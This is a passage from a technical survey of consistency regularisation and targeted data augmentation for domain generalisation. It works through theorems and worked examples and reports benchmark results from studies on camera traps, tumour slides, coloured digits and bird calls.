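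If a model makes the same predictions on images and their augmented copies, the distributions of those predictions also match, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose a model gives class 1 a score of 0.9 on an image of a 5 and 0.6 on an image of a 7, but gives the recoloured copies 0.6 and 0.9 respectively. The two distributions of scores match, yet the model is inconsistent on both digits.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, construct an example where this reduces accuracy. The label is 1 when a hidden quantity c is at least 0. The model's inputs are x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is an offset that depends on the domain, like the constant a badly calibrated instrument might add to every reading. All values within each range below are equally likely.

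| Domain | Offset a | c, class 0 | c, class 1 | x₁, class 0 | x₁, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Test | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, and a threshold of 1.5 separates the classes perfectly. In the test domain, that threshold misclassifies three-quarters of class 1, and accuracy drops to 62.5%. Correctly pairing each object with itself across the training domains would have revealed the problem, because x₁ is always 1 higher in the second domain than in the first for the same object. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, stays the same for each object across domains, and classifies correctly in every domain.

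### Matching the same object across domains

Mahajan and colleagues define invariance through objects. An object is a set of inputs that share the features that determine their label, such as photographs of one person from several angles. Their method, perfect matching, penalises the distance between the model's features for the same object in different domains. An original and its augmented copy are two views of one object, so consistency training is the case of matching in which a program generates the second view.

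On artificial data with a simple nuisance feature and a more complex feature that determines the label, accuracy in the new domain was 57.6% with ordinary training, 53.0% with domain-adversarial training and 64.7% with the best of the methods that match distributions. Perfect matching reached 77.8%, but it chose the pairs using the label-determining feature's true value, which a developer would not normally know.

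*Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (2017) takes a similar approach with images known to show the same person or object. It groups images by class and identity and penalises the variance of the prediction, or of the loss, within each group. For two images with predictions p and p′, the variance of the prediction is (p − p′)²/4, which is a squared consistency penalty multiplied by a constant. The method needs no domain labels, and only a small fraction of the images need a known identity.

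Many datasets do not contain the same object in two domains. For these, Mahajan and colleagues propose MatchDG, which estimates the pairs:

1. The program pairs each example at random with one of the same class from another domain.
2. It trains the features with a contrastive loss, which makes paired examples more similar to each other than to examples of other classes.
3. After every few passes through the data, it pairs each example with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain, then continues training.
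4. It uses the final features to choose pairs, and trains a classifier with a matching penalty on them.

The contrastive loss for a pair is

−log[e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(s_i/τ))]

where s is the similarity between the paired examples' features, each s_i is the similarity to an example of another class, and τ sets the scale. With two such examples and identical features for every input, the loss is log 3, about 1.1, whatever the value of τ. Unlike a bare consistency penalty, this loss therefore stays high if the model ignores its input.

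The quality of the pairs strongly affects accuracy. Mahajan and colleagues trained networks on pictures of clothing rotated by 30, 45 and 60 degrees and tested them at 0 and 90 degrees. Accuracy was 36.1% with ordinary training, 38.4% with random pairs from the same class, 43.8% with pairs found by MatchDG and 54.0% with the true pairs. In a separate check on the clothing pictures, about 18% of MatchDG's pairs were true pairs.

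Results on chest X-rays were mixed. The researchers shifted the training images of patients without pneumonia downwards, creating a misleading cue absent from the test source. The estimated pairs raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.2% on one source but lowered it slightly on the other two. Adding pairs of originals and augmented copies raised accuracy to 64.3% on the first source and from 53.4% to 57.6% on the second. On the third, accuracy with these added pairs was 60.6%, compared with 60.9% for ordinary training and 63.3% for invariant risk minimisation. The augmented pairs, which were correct by construction, therefore produced most of the gain on the first two sources.

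Contrastive learning can also work without class labels, by pairing each image with an augmented copy and contrasting it with other images. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) shows theoretically that augmentation can separate content from style in this self-supervised setting. The choice of augmentation determines what counts as content and what counts as style. If the copies keep a digit's shape but change its colour, features that agree on every pair cannot depend on colour, while the contrast with other digits makes the model less likely to discard shape. But if the copies never change stroke thickness, the model can treat thickness as content, even if it is irrelevant to the task.

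Paired examples are also not enough to fully identify which features cause the label. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, even when the objects and domains are known, different sets of causal features can produce the same data. So matching can find features that are stable across the observed pairs without showing that they determine the label.

### Model-based domain generalisation

Robey and colleagues derive pairwise consistency from an assumption about how domains differ. They suppose that a function G turns an underlying example x into its version in domain e, written G(x, e), and that this change does not affect the probabilities of the labels. For the tumour slides, x can be thought of as the tissue and G(x, e) as its image after hospital e has stained and scanned it. The goal is the lowest possible risk in the worst domain:

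minimise over f: max over e of E[ℓ(f(G(X, e)), Y)]

Now consider only models that give the same output on every version of an example. Their risk is equal in all domains, so the maximum disappears and the problem becomes

minimise over f: E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], subject to f(x) = f(G(x, e)) for almost every x and every e

This step holds among invariant models. It does not by itself show that the best model of any kind is invariant.

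Exact equality is hard to enforce in a neural network, so Robey and colleagues allow a small tolerance γ:

E[D(f(X), f(G(X, e)))] ≤ γ for every e

where D is the KL divergence. They then train with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the network and the weight of the penalty in turn:

1. The program updates the network to lower the classification loss plus λ times the consistency penalty.
2. It updates the weight to max(0, λ + η · (penalty − γ)), where η is a step size.

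Suppose the tolerance γ is 0.025, the step size η is 2 and the weight λ is 1. A penalty of 0.125 raises the weight to 1.2, and a penalty of 0.005 lowers it to 0.96. The weight grows while the inconsistency penalty is above the tolerance and shrinks while it is below, so the developer can choose how much inconsistency to accept without having to guess the weight that achieves it.

Robey and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the solution can be from that of the exact problem. The bound tightens with a smaller tolerance, a more flexible network and more examples. But it assumes the true G, so it does not account for errors in the image-to-image network that approximates G in practice.

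They tested the method on the coloured digits by holding out each of the three domains in turn. The columns show how often colour agreed with the label in the held-out domain.

| Training | 90% | 80% | 10% | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.0% | 50.1% | 10.0% | 36.7% |
| Plain augmentation with the learned G | 72.0% | 50.7% | 22.5% | 48.3% |
| Consistency penalty, fixed weight | 73.3% | 73.7% | 27.2% | 58.1% |
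| Consistency penalty, primal-dual | 73.7% | 68.4% | 63.5% | 68.5% |

The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 40.7%. Nearly all the advantage of the primal-dual method over a fixed weight came from the domain with reversed colours. There the penalty was too high early in training, so the primal-dual method raised the weight until the model became consistent. With a fixed weight, the penalty stayed well above the tolerance.

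However, a fixed weight can be enough. Huang and colleagues reached about 72% with a fixed weight on their own version of the coloured digits, though their program recoloured the digits directly instead of learning the change from data. The primal-dual method may therefore have done better partly because the fixed weight it was compared with was poorly chosen.

The coloured digits also violate the assumptions behind the method, since the label influences the colour and the strength of that link varies between domains. The method can still succeed because a model that gives the same answer for a red and a green 5 cannot use colour. On PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the method averaged 85.6%, compared with 83.0% for ordinary training and 83.7% for the best alternative.

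### How far to move the data

Bouyahia and colleagues study how strong an augmentation should be. They define the diameter of a group of transformations as the greatest distance any of them can move an input. They bound the gap between a model's loss on augmented training data and its expected loss on new data from the original domain. The bound has three terms, which measure how much augmentation changes the data distribution, how much the model depends on the particular training examples, and how much it depends on the particular transformations drawn.

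A small diameter keeps the augmented data close to the originals but does little to prevent overfitting. A large one can make the model less dependent on individual examples, but it also changes the distribution more and increases sensitivity to the choice of alterations. This trade-off helps explain why very strong augmentation can reduce in-domain accuracy. It is a poor guide to the best strength for a new domain, because the first term penalises any move away from the original data, even one towards the slides of a new hospital.

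### Learning from the domains already observed

When developers cannot simulate a shift, they may still be able to learn from differences between domains they have observed. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, do this with two domains and a predictor that is linear in its coefficients β. They prove that

worst-case risk = ½(R₁(β) + R₂(β)) + (γ/2) · R_Δ⁺(β)

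The first term is the average risk in the two observed domains. The second penalises coefficients that fit the difference between the domains poorly. γ sets how large a shift the guarantee covers and is not a tolerance here.

Suppose there is a single input x, and the average of x² is 3 in one domain and 1 in the other, while the average of xy is 5 in the first and 2 in the second. Ordinary least squares on the pooled data gives a coefficient of (5 + 2)/(3 + 1) = 1.75. Using only the differences between the domains gives (5 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1.5, the value at which a small change in the coefficient would affect the risk equally in both domains. The robust estimate moves from 1.75 towards 1.5 as γ grows, and is 1.625 at γ = 2. Unlike risk extrapolation, this method does not require the two risks to be equal, so one domain can be noisier than the other.

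The guarantee requires no causal model or knowledge of which features are nuisances. It covers new domains whose averages of squares and products stay within limits set by the two observed domains and γ. If two hospitals differ in their scanners but not in their patients' ages, increasing γ protects against larger scanner differences but not against a shift in age.

A model that ignores every nuisance feature may still fail under distribution shift if it has learned too few of the invariant features. In *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, Kim, Lim and Song (2022) give the example of a classifier that recognises ducks only by their webbed feet. Its predictions would stay the same if a program replaced the grass in the background with sand, but it would fail on a duck swimming in a pond, where its feet are hidden. They argue that a model should also learn the beak and the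 tail, and they propose training it so that the loss in the worst domain stays low even when the network's weights change slightly. A consistency penalty alone does not push the model to learn these additional features, because the penalty is already zero for a classifier that uses only the feet.

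## The argument from stability under simulated shift to accuracy in a new domain

Consistency training can make predictions stable under simulated shift, but developers want accuracy on real data from a new domain. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* proves a theorem that connects the two. The theorem's conditions are strict, and a stable model can fail in a different way depending on which condition is violated.

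### When stability guarantees the best possible predictions

The theorem assumes that hidden label-determining features, c, and nuisance features, n, generate every input x, and that the label depends only on c. In a photograph of a cow, c might be the animal's shape and n the background. Every domain has the same process for producing x from c and n, and the same P(y | c), the probability of label y given c. Domains differ only in how often each combination of c and n occurs.

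The model must meet two conditions:

1. It has the lowest possible logarithmic loss in the source domain, which supplies the training data.
2. It gives the same class probabilities for any two inputs that share their label-determining features.

It then also has the lowest possible loss in any target domain whose label-determining features all occur in the source. This result also requires that identical inputs never have different label-determining features.

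The proof is short. By the second condition, the model's output depends only on c, so we can write it as q(y | c). The source loss is then

L_source = Σ_c P_source(c) · H(c), with H(c) = −Σ_y P(y | c) log q(y | c)

Each H(c) involves a different part of q, so the total is lowest only if H(c) is at its minimum for every c that occurs in the source. The target loss is a sum of the same terms with different weights, P_target(c). Every term is already at its minimum, so the target loss is too.

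A small example shows what consistency adds. Suppose the training photographs of cows and camels divide as follows.

| | Grass | Desert |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 50% | 0% |
| Camel | 10% | 40% |

If a training set has no photographs of cows in the desert, a classifier could get every training photograph right by answering "camel" for every desert scene and using the animal's shape only on grass. A classifier that always uses shape would also get them all right, so the training loss cannot distinguish the two. They disagree only on cows in the desert. In a new domain where such cows make up 40% of the photographs, the first classifier would score 60% and the second 100%.

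Now suppose a program pastes the cows onto desert backgrounds. The first classifier changes its answer between the original and edited images, so a consistency penalty raises its loss. The classification loss trains the classifier to label cows on grass correctly, and the consistency penalty trains it to give the same label to cows in the desert. But if the training data had no camels, consistency would only require the same answer for camels on grass and in the desert, and would not determine what that answer should be.

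Wang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization with Causal Invariant Transformations*, ran a larger version of this test with ten digits. In training, each digit appeared in only two foreground colours and two background colours, while the test images had random colours. The training set also included the black-and-white originals. Ordinary training on these images scored 13.3%, close to chance, and the best of five other methods scored 28.1%. Penalising the difference between the outputs for each coloured digit and its original raised accuracy to 96.9%. The researchers knew the nuisance feature and could remove it completely, which is seldom possible with a real shift.

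### The practical argument

Developers can compare outputs only on a limited number of artificial pairs, whereas the theorem requires equal outputs on all pairs that share their label-determining features. The paper that proves it acknowledges that this condition is difficult to verify or fully attain. The practical argument therefore rests on six premises:

1. The model is accurate in the source domain.
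2. The alterations keep the correct label.
3. Real domains differ from the source only by changes of the simulated kind.
4. Stability on the training pairs extends to new inputs.
5. The target's label-determining features all occurred in training.
6. The relation between those features and the label is the same in the target.

### Source accuracy and rare cases

High average accuracy in the source domain can hide failures on rare cases. Suppose one tumour subtype makes up 1% of the training slides and the model misclassifies all of those slides. The model's source accuracy can still be 99%, but at a hospital where the subtype makes up 30% of the slides, its accuracy can be at most 70% if it keeps making the same error.

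If the other premises hold, this damage is limited, because a consistent model has the same error rate for a given c in both domains. If no c is more than r times as common in the target as in the source, the target error is at most r times the source error. With a source error of 2% and r = 5, the target error is at most 10%. Developers can also measure accuracy separately for each subtype they know about.

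### Alterations that change some of the labels

Cropping a photograph of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads a model is supposed to find. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) therefore used no augmentation for this task, which ruled out two of the planned methods.

Other alterations keep the label for one class but change the evidence for another. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* tests this by pasting a small second animal into the background of every camera-trap photograph. Training with targeted augmentation and no penalty scored 28.2. The four penalties that compare outputs or features for all classes scored lower, from 23.9 to 26.3. Logit attribution matching, which is designed for such alterations, scored 29.8. A suitable penalty can therefore still help when an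 alteration preserves only the true label.

### Differences that the simulation leaves out

The argument assumes that real domains differ only by the simulated changes, which is rarely plausible. For example, a program that recolours slides does not reproduce another scanner's resolution. Model-based domain generalisation relies on a similar assumption.

Wang and colleagues offer a partial reply by proving that developers need not simulate every nuisance change directly. A smaller set of alterations is enough if finite chains of them connect every pair of inputs with the same label-determining features. For example, a model whose output never changes under a one-degree rotation must also give the same output under any whole-degree rotation.

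But chains of colour changes will never produce a new resolution. The predictions must also stay equal at every input along the chain, while a penalty on one-degree rotations of the training images applies only to the first step. If each step changes the prediction slightly, the changes can add up.

Consistency can still help when the simulation is incomplete. On PACS, Wang and colleagues trained image-to-image networks to translate between the three training styles, then tested the classifier on the fourth. When sketches were held out, none of the translated copies was a sketch, but accuracy on sketches was still higher with a consistency penalty (84.7%) than with plain augmentation on the same kind of copies (80.5%). The theorem does not guarantee such a gain, so only tests on held-out domains can establish it.

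### Stability beyond the training pairs

A network can learn to classify each training pair correctly without learning a general rule about the alteration. In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied this using handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, excluding 9s, which look like upside-down 6s. They compared networks trained on rotated copies, networks trained with an added penalty on differences in logits, and networks with the symmetry built into their first layer.

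They also mapped the pixels that most influenced each prediction, rotated the maps back to a common orientation, and measured their similarity. The similarity is 1 if the network uses the same parts of the digit at every angle.

| Network | Accuracy | Logit difference | Similarity of influential pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in symmetry | 94.6% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Plain augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.17 |
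| Consistency penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The network trained with plain augmentation had nearly the same accuracy as the one with built-in symmetry, but it relied on different features at different angles. When Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended the digits into pictures of clothing, its predictions quickly became inconsistent under rotation. The other two kinds of network stayed consistent even when the blend was mostly clothing.

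The penalty therefore answers part of the objection, but it lowered accuracy by about six points. It also made the networks less sensitive to input changes in general, not just to rotation. A weaker penalty might have reduced accuracy less, since the researchers chose its weight to make the similarity at least 0.95. The added stability did not always protect accuracy as the images changed. The penalised networks kept more of their original accuracy than the augmented ones in a parallel test with sideways shifts, but not in the test with rotations.

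*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) found that networks trained on augmented data can look invariant on familiar images but vary much more on novel ones. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) trained networks on rotated images of either digits or clothing, then tested each network on the other collection. The results suggest that learned invariance can interpolate between training examples but extrapolates poorly beyond them.

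These last networks and those of Moskalev and colleagues were fully connected, with no built-in assumptions about images. Convolutional networks may do better. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* found that the rotation invariance such networks learn from augmentation carries over somewhat to unfamiliar data, though it describes built-in symmetry as safer where invariance is critical.

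### New objects and new labelling rules

A classifier trained only on cows and camels will be wrong about every goat, however stable its predictions are. Accuracy can also fall when the classes stay the same but their members change. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses a task with broad categories whose source and target domains contain different subclasses, as if a model learned "dog" from poodles and was then tested on Labradors. Accuracy was 91.9% in the source domain and 56.7% in the target. The network's features came from SwAV, which trains a network to assign altered copies of an image to the same cluster, so this kind of consistency did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

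The harm is limited when unfamiliar features are rare. If they occur in 3% of target inputs, they can lower accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

A change in the labelling rule can also affect familiar inputs. One hospital might count any stray tumour cell as spread, while another counts only clusters above a certain size. The same slide could then have different correct labels at the two hospitals. Robey and colleagues call such a change concept shift and exclude it from their theory. No consistency penalty can correct it, and developers cannot detect it from unlabelled slides, because the images may be exactly the same. Developers can, however, ask the new hospital what rule it uses.

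The theorem also fails if a nuisance feature carries information about the label that the label-determining features lack. This happens with the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues, where colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training domains, so ignoring colour is not optimal in those domains. For such cases, Wang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that a consistent model with the lowest source loss has the lowest possible worst-case loss over all domains their assumptions allow, but not necessarily the lowest loss in each domain.

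### Class frequencies

A change in class frequencies is harmless if the features determine the label with certainty, but not if they leave it in doubt. Suppose a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it. If half the patients are ill, a patient with the shadow has an 80% chance of being ill. If only 10% are ill, the chance is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

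The best prediction changes from ill to healthy even though the shadow looks the same. A model that was perfectly stable and calibrated in the source domain would be overconfident in the new one.

If the class frequencies have changed but each class looks the same as before, developers can correct the model's probabilities. They multiply each class probability by that class's frequency in the target domain divided by its frequency in the source domain, then rescale the results to sum to 1. For example, if the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the frequency ratios are 0.2 and 1.8, the products are 0.16 and 0.36, which rescale to 31% and 69%. Under the same condition, developers can estimate the target frequencies from unlabelled data.

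That condition often fails in practice. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of COVID-19. The share of positive cases changed over the epidemic, but so did treatment, the ages of infected people and the virus.

### What developers can check before deployment

| Premise | Before deployment | With data from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the source | Test on new source examples, by class and subtype | Not needed |
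| Alterations keep the label | Ask people to inspect a sample of pairs | Not needed |
| Simulation covers the real differences | Test on a known domain held out of training | Unlabelled data may expose differences; labels show how much they matter |
| Stability extends to new inputs | Count flips on new source examples and held-out domains | Alter unlabelled target inputs and count flips |
| Target features occurred in training | Rely on knowledge of the target | Unlabelled data may expose unfamiliar inputs; labels confirm them |
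| Same relation between features and label | Compare the labelling rules and expected class frequencies | Labelled data |

Without target data, researchers can test only the first two premises fairly directly. With unlabelled target data, they can also test stability directly, although a stable model may still be wrong.

### How consistency can spread correct labels

Another argument for consistency comes from the theory of semi-supervised learning, where the developer has unlabelled target data and uses consistency to correct a classifier's mistakes on them. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, begin with a classifier trained on the source. Its predictions on the target images, called pseudolabels, are partly wrong. A second classifier then learns to match the pseudolabels while giving each target image the same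 prediction after the image is altered.

Wei and colleagues call two images neighbours if an altered version of one can come close enough to an altered version of the other. Their argument makes two assumptions about neighbours:

- **Expansion:** within a class, any sufficiently small set of images has a neighbourhood at least c times as large as the set. Here c is a number, not the label-determining features.
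- **Separation:** images of different classes are rarely neighbours. More exactly, a perfect classifier would change its answer under some allowed alteration for at most a small share μ of the images.

Suppose the target has 100 images of dogs, and the source classifier labels 90 of them "dog" and 10 "wolf". If c = 6, the ten mislabelled images and their neighbours number at least 60, so at least 50 of the neighbours are labelled "dog". A consistent classifier that labels the ten "wolf" must also label those 50 "wolf", which contradicts at least 50 pseudolabels. Labelling all 100 images "dog" contradicts only ten. The consistent classifier that best fits the pseudolabels therefore corrects the mistakes.

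Wei and colleagues prove that

error ≤ 2/(c − 1) · pseudolabel error + 2c/(c − 1) · μ

If c = 6, μ = 0.5%, and 10% of the pseudolabels in each class are wrong, the error is at most 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%. The theorem requires c to be above 3 and fewer than a third of the pseudolabels in each class to be wrong. If most pseudolabels in a class are wrong, consistency regularisation may spread the mistakes instead of correcting them.

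Expansion is an assumption about all the images that a class could contain, but the images in a training set are usually too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues tested whether the assumption was realistic by searching everything an image generator could produce for neighbours of misclassified images. They found close neighbours that were correctly classified, but the nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. The argument therefore relies on the network to extend consistency from its training images to the images between them.

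Cai and colleagues allow the source classifier to be entirely wrong in the target. They divide each class into groups and assume that each source group connects to a matching target group through neighbours, so that the label can spread from poodles to Labradors. Their bound is

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ

where r is the most by which any group's share grows from source to target. In every source group, the correct answer must be more common than any particular wrong answer by at least γ. With c = 2, r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1%, the target error is at most 9.6%. If μ is 1%, the bound is 96%, which is almost no guarantee at all.

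This argument needs unlabelled target data because consistency must hold along the whole path from source to target. If the consistency penalty is applied only to poodles, a classifier could be consistent on every poodle and still change its answer on Labradors. Cai and colleagues show that another unlabelled collection can replace the target data if it covers both domains. Simulated copies could do the same only if they covered the target, which again assumes that the simulation includes the real differences between the domains.

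Cai and colleagues used FixMatch in their experiment with changed subclasses. FixMatch takes a pseudolabel from a mildly altered image and trains the model to predict that label on a strongly altered version. This raised target accuracy from 56.7% to 72.6%, while the better of two methods that match feature distributions reached 64.0%.

### Results with unlabelled data from new domains

Sagawa and colleagues tested such methods on the WILDS datasets after adding unlabelled data. Besides FixMatch and SwAV, they used Noisy Student, which fully trains a teacher, then trains a student on altered images with the teacher's pseudolabels. The scores below are accuracy for the tumour slides, worst-region accuracy for the satellite images, and a score that weights all species equally for the camera traps.

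| Training | Tumour slides | Satellite images | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.8 | 33.7 | 30.6 |
| Plain augmentation | 82.0 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| FixMatch | 71.0 | 32.1 | 31.0 |
| Noisy Student | 86.7 | 37.8 | 32.1 |
| SwAV | 91.4 | 36.3 | 29.0 |

Noisy Student and SwAV helped on the tumour slides and satellite images, where the unlabelled data came from the target domain. No method beat plain augmentation on the camera traps, where the unlabelled data came from other cameras. The methods also did not clearly improve on training without unlabelled data on poverty mapping, wheat, molecules or text, though most of these tests used no augmentation.

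FixMatch failed even on the tumour slides, although it had done well on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that continually updating its pseudolabels from the start of training harms its performance. This would fit the theory of Wei and colleagues, which starts with a fixed classifier that is already mostly right. Scores on the satellite images could also have been much higher, as training with the true labels of the additional images scored 58.7.

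Garg and colleagues compared 13 methods, only some of which use consistency, under shifts that can also change class frequencies. They built 560 source-target pairs from 14 datasets and changed the target's class frequencies at random. When the frequencies changed little or not at all, the methods often did better than training on source data alone. Under the most severe changes, all the popular methods except Noisy Student tended to do worse than that baseline.

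Two corrections repaired much of the damage. The first balanced the classes in the source and the pseudolabels in the target at each pass through the data. The second estimated the target's class frequencies after training and adjusted the predictions to match. Together they often added 2 to 10 points of accuracy when class frequencies changed greatly, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when the frequencies stayed the same. With both corrections, FixMatch gave the best overall results on images. On text, which was not augmented, training on the source alone and adjusting the predictions for the new class frequencies worked best.

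## When the model becomes stable against information it needs

A consistency penalty trains a model to ignore whatever the alterations change. If the alterations change something that helps identify the right answer, the model can become more stable but less accurate.

Camera traps show how easily this can happen. A camera trap is a fixed camera that photographs passing animals, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied photographs from 243 training cameras, some in dry Kenyan savanna and others in Guatemalan forest. The number of trees in the background is irrelevant to the species, and a model that memorises such details will do badly at a new camera. But the background also reveals the habitat, and a wild African elephant is very unlikely to appear in Guatemala. Habitat is most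 useful for identifying an animal that is blurred, distant or half hidden.

Suppose a blurred shape fits two species equally well. In savanna, 90% of such shapes are the first species, and in forest, 90% are the second. If half the photographs come from each habitat, a model that uses the background to identify the habitat is right 90% of the time, while one that ignores the background is right 50%. The theorem on stability and optimal predictions does not cover cases like this.

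### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues classify features by whether they vary between domains and whether they help to predict the label in new domains.

| | Helps to predict the label | Does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Varies between domains | Habitat | Number of trees |
| Distributed alike in all domains | The animal's shape | Which way the animal faces |

This classification refers to all possible domains, and it can look different in a small set of training domains. If only one training camera has photographed elephants, and that camera faces three trees, the three trees may predict elephants very well in the training data. Adding more cameras would correct this mistake, but adding more photographs from the same cameras would not.

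The classification leads to three kinds of augmentation. A generic augmentation, such as flipping the picture, changes only features that have the same distribution at every camera. A domain-invariant augmentation randomises everything that differs between cameras, including the habitat. A targeted augmentation randomises the trees but keeps the habitat.

### The cost of each augmentation in a linear model

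Gao and colleagues compared the three in a linear regression with p domain-dependent features. Each domain has its own mean for each feature, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ², and examples scatter around these means with variance σ². The target depends on the means of a few predictive features, and the remaining features are spurious. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is above 1 when features vary more between domains than within them. The analysis assumes unlimited examples from each of D training domains, so only the number of domains is limited.

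The excess risk is the expected squared error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Write β for the true coefficients of the predictive features and

C = τ²γ²‖β‖² / (1 + γ²)

which is the cost of ignoring all the domain-dependent features. The last column of the table gives the results for 5 predictive and 500 spurious features, γ² = 10 and 250 training domains.

| Augmentation | Excess risk | Example |
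|---|---|---|
| None, or generic | At least C(1 − D/p), if D is below p | At least 0.50C |
| Domain-invariant | Exactly C, for any D | C |
| Targeted | Falls at the rate log D / D | At most about 0.034C |

Without augmentation, the model cannot learn enough from 250 domains, because their means vary in only 250 of the 505 possible directions. The means do not differ in the remaining 255 directions, so the model gives those directions zero weight. On average, those directions contain 255/505 of the squared length of the true coefficients, which gives a loss of 0.50C. The actual loss is higher because this bound leaves out errors in the other 250 directions. Generic augmentation does not change the result because it adds no new domains.

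Domain-invariant augmentation replaces all 505 features with random values. The model then gives them all zero weight and loses exactly C, however many domains it has.

Targeted augmentation replaces only the 500 spurious features, which leaves five to learn from 250 domains. Writing k for the number of predictive features, the bound is

C · [1/D + 2(k + 2) log(4Dk) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]

where r is any number between 0 and 1 that satisfies D > 2(k + 2) log(4Dk)/(1 − r)². With r = 0.3, this condition requires about 243 domains, and the two terms in the brackets are 0.004 and 0.030. Without augmentation, even the lower bound does not fall to 0.034C until there are about 488 domains.

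The proof that targeted augmentation beats no augmentation covers only 240 to 311 domains in this example, but simulations with the same numbers of features also showed an advantage outside that range. When Gao and colleagues cut the simulated data to 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation helped too, because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. Domain-invariant augmentation did better than no augmentation when there were few domains and worse when there were many. Discarding the habitat can therefore be reasonable for a developer with only a few cameras.

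The theory also assumes that new domains come from the same pool as the training domains, so that habitat still predicts species as it did in training. A camera in a zoo would break this assumption, and a model that used habitat might then do worse than one that ignored it. Gao and colleagues aim for good average performance at realistic new cameras, and argue that guarding against unrealistic cases, such as an elephant in Guatemala, lowers accuracy on the shifts that do occur.

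### Copy-paste and stain jitter

For the camera traps, Gao and colleagues used a targeted augmentation called copy-paste:

1. The program cuts the animal out of its photograph, using a mask that marks the animal's pixels.
2. It collects the empty photographs from training cameras that have also recorded that species.
3. It picks one of these at random and pastes the animal onto it.

Using only cameras that have recorded the same species roughly preserves the habitat, because those cameras are likely to be in similar places. Gao and colleagues checked this by pasting animals onto backgrounds from the same country instead, which gave almost the same score at new cameras (36.7 against 36.5).

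For the tumour slides, they used stain colour jitter, which varies the apparent amount of dye. Each dye absorbs light, so the logarithm of a pixel's brightness indicates how much dye is present. The program computes

S = −log(x + ε) · M⁻¹

x′ = exp[−(αS + b) · M] − ε

where x is the pixel's colour, S the amounts of dye, M a fixed matrix that describes how strongly each dye absorbs red, green and blue light, and ε a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The random multiplier α lies within 5% or 10% of 1, depending on the chosen strength, and the random offset b lies within 0.05 or 0.1 of zero.

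For example, if a single dye is present in the amount 0.5, then e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the light passes through. If α = 1.1 and b = 0.05, the amount becomes 0.6 and 55% passes through.

Jitter doesn't change the shapes of the cells. These shapes also differ between hospitals, because the patients' cancers were at different stages. Most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage of cancer, while nearly half of those at the third had a later stage. An augmentation that removed every difference between hospitals would therefore also remove some of the evidence for cancer.

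Gao and colleagues also assembled BirdCalls, a collection of five-second recordings for recognising 31 bird species, made with 12 microphones in Hawaii, the Amazon Basin and the north-eastern United States. Background insect noise helps identify the region and therefore the likely species, but the microphone's volume setting does not. The targeted augmentation pastes a call onto another recording from the same region, then varies the colours of the spectrogram, a picture of the sound, to imitate other volume settings.

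### Results at new cameras, hospitals and microphones

The table gives accuracy for the tumour slides and macro F1, a score that weights all classes equally, for the other two tasks.

| Training | Camera traps | Tumour slides | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2 | 65.2 | 27.8 |
| Domain-adversarial | 28.6 | 64.5 | 27.0 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 27.8 | 62.4 | 28.3 |
| Best generic augmentation | 33.3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
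| Targeted augmentation | 36.5 | 90.5 | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best alternative by 3.2 points on the camera traps, 15.2 on the tumour slides and 6.0 on the bird calls. It also raised in-domain scores. On the camera traps it increased effective robustness, whereas generic augmentations only moved models along the usual line relating in-domain to out-of-domain performance.

To test whether the habitat matters, Gao and colleagues removed the restriction on backgrounds. When they pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, the score fell from 36.5 to 34.7. When they pasted bird calls onto recordings from any region, it fell from 37.8 to 33.7. The in-domain score on BirdCalls did not fall (it was 76.0 without the restriction and 75.6 with it), so a developer who tested only on familiar microphones would have missed the drop on unfamiliar ones.

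Even without the restriction, models trained with either augmentation scored well above those trained ordinarily. Randomising the habitat removed about 30% of the gain on the camera traps and 40% on the bird calls. So an imperfect augmentation can still be worth using, which does not follow from the linear theory, with its constant loss of C.

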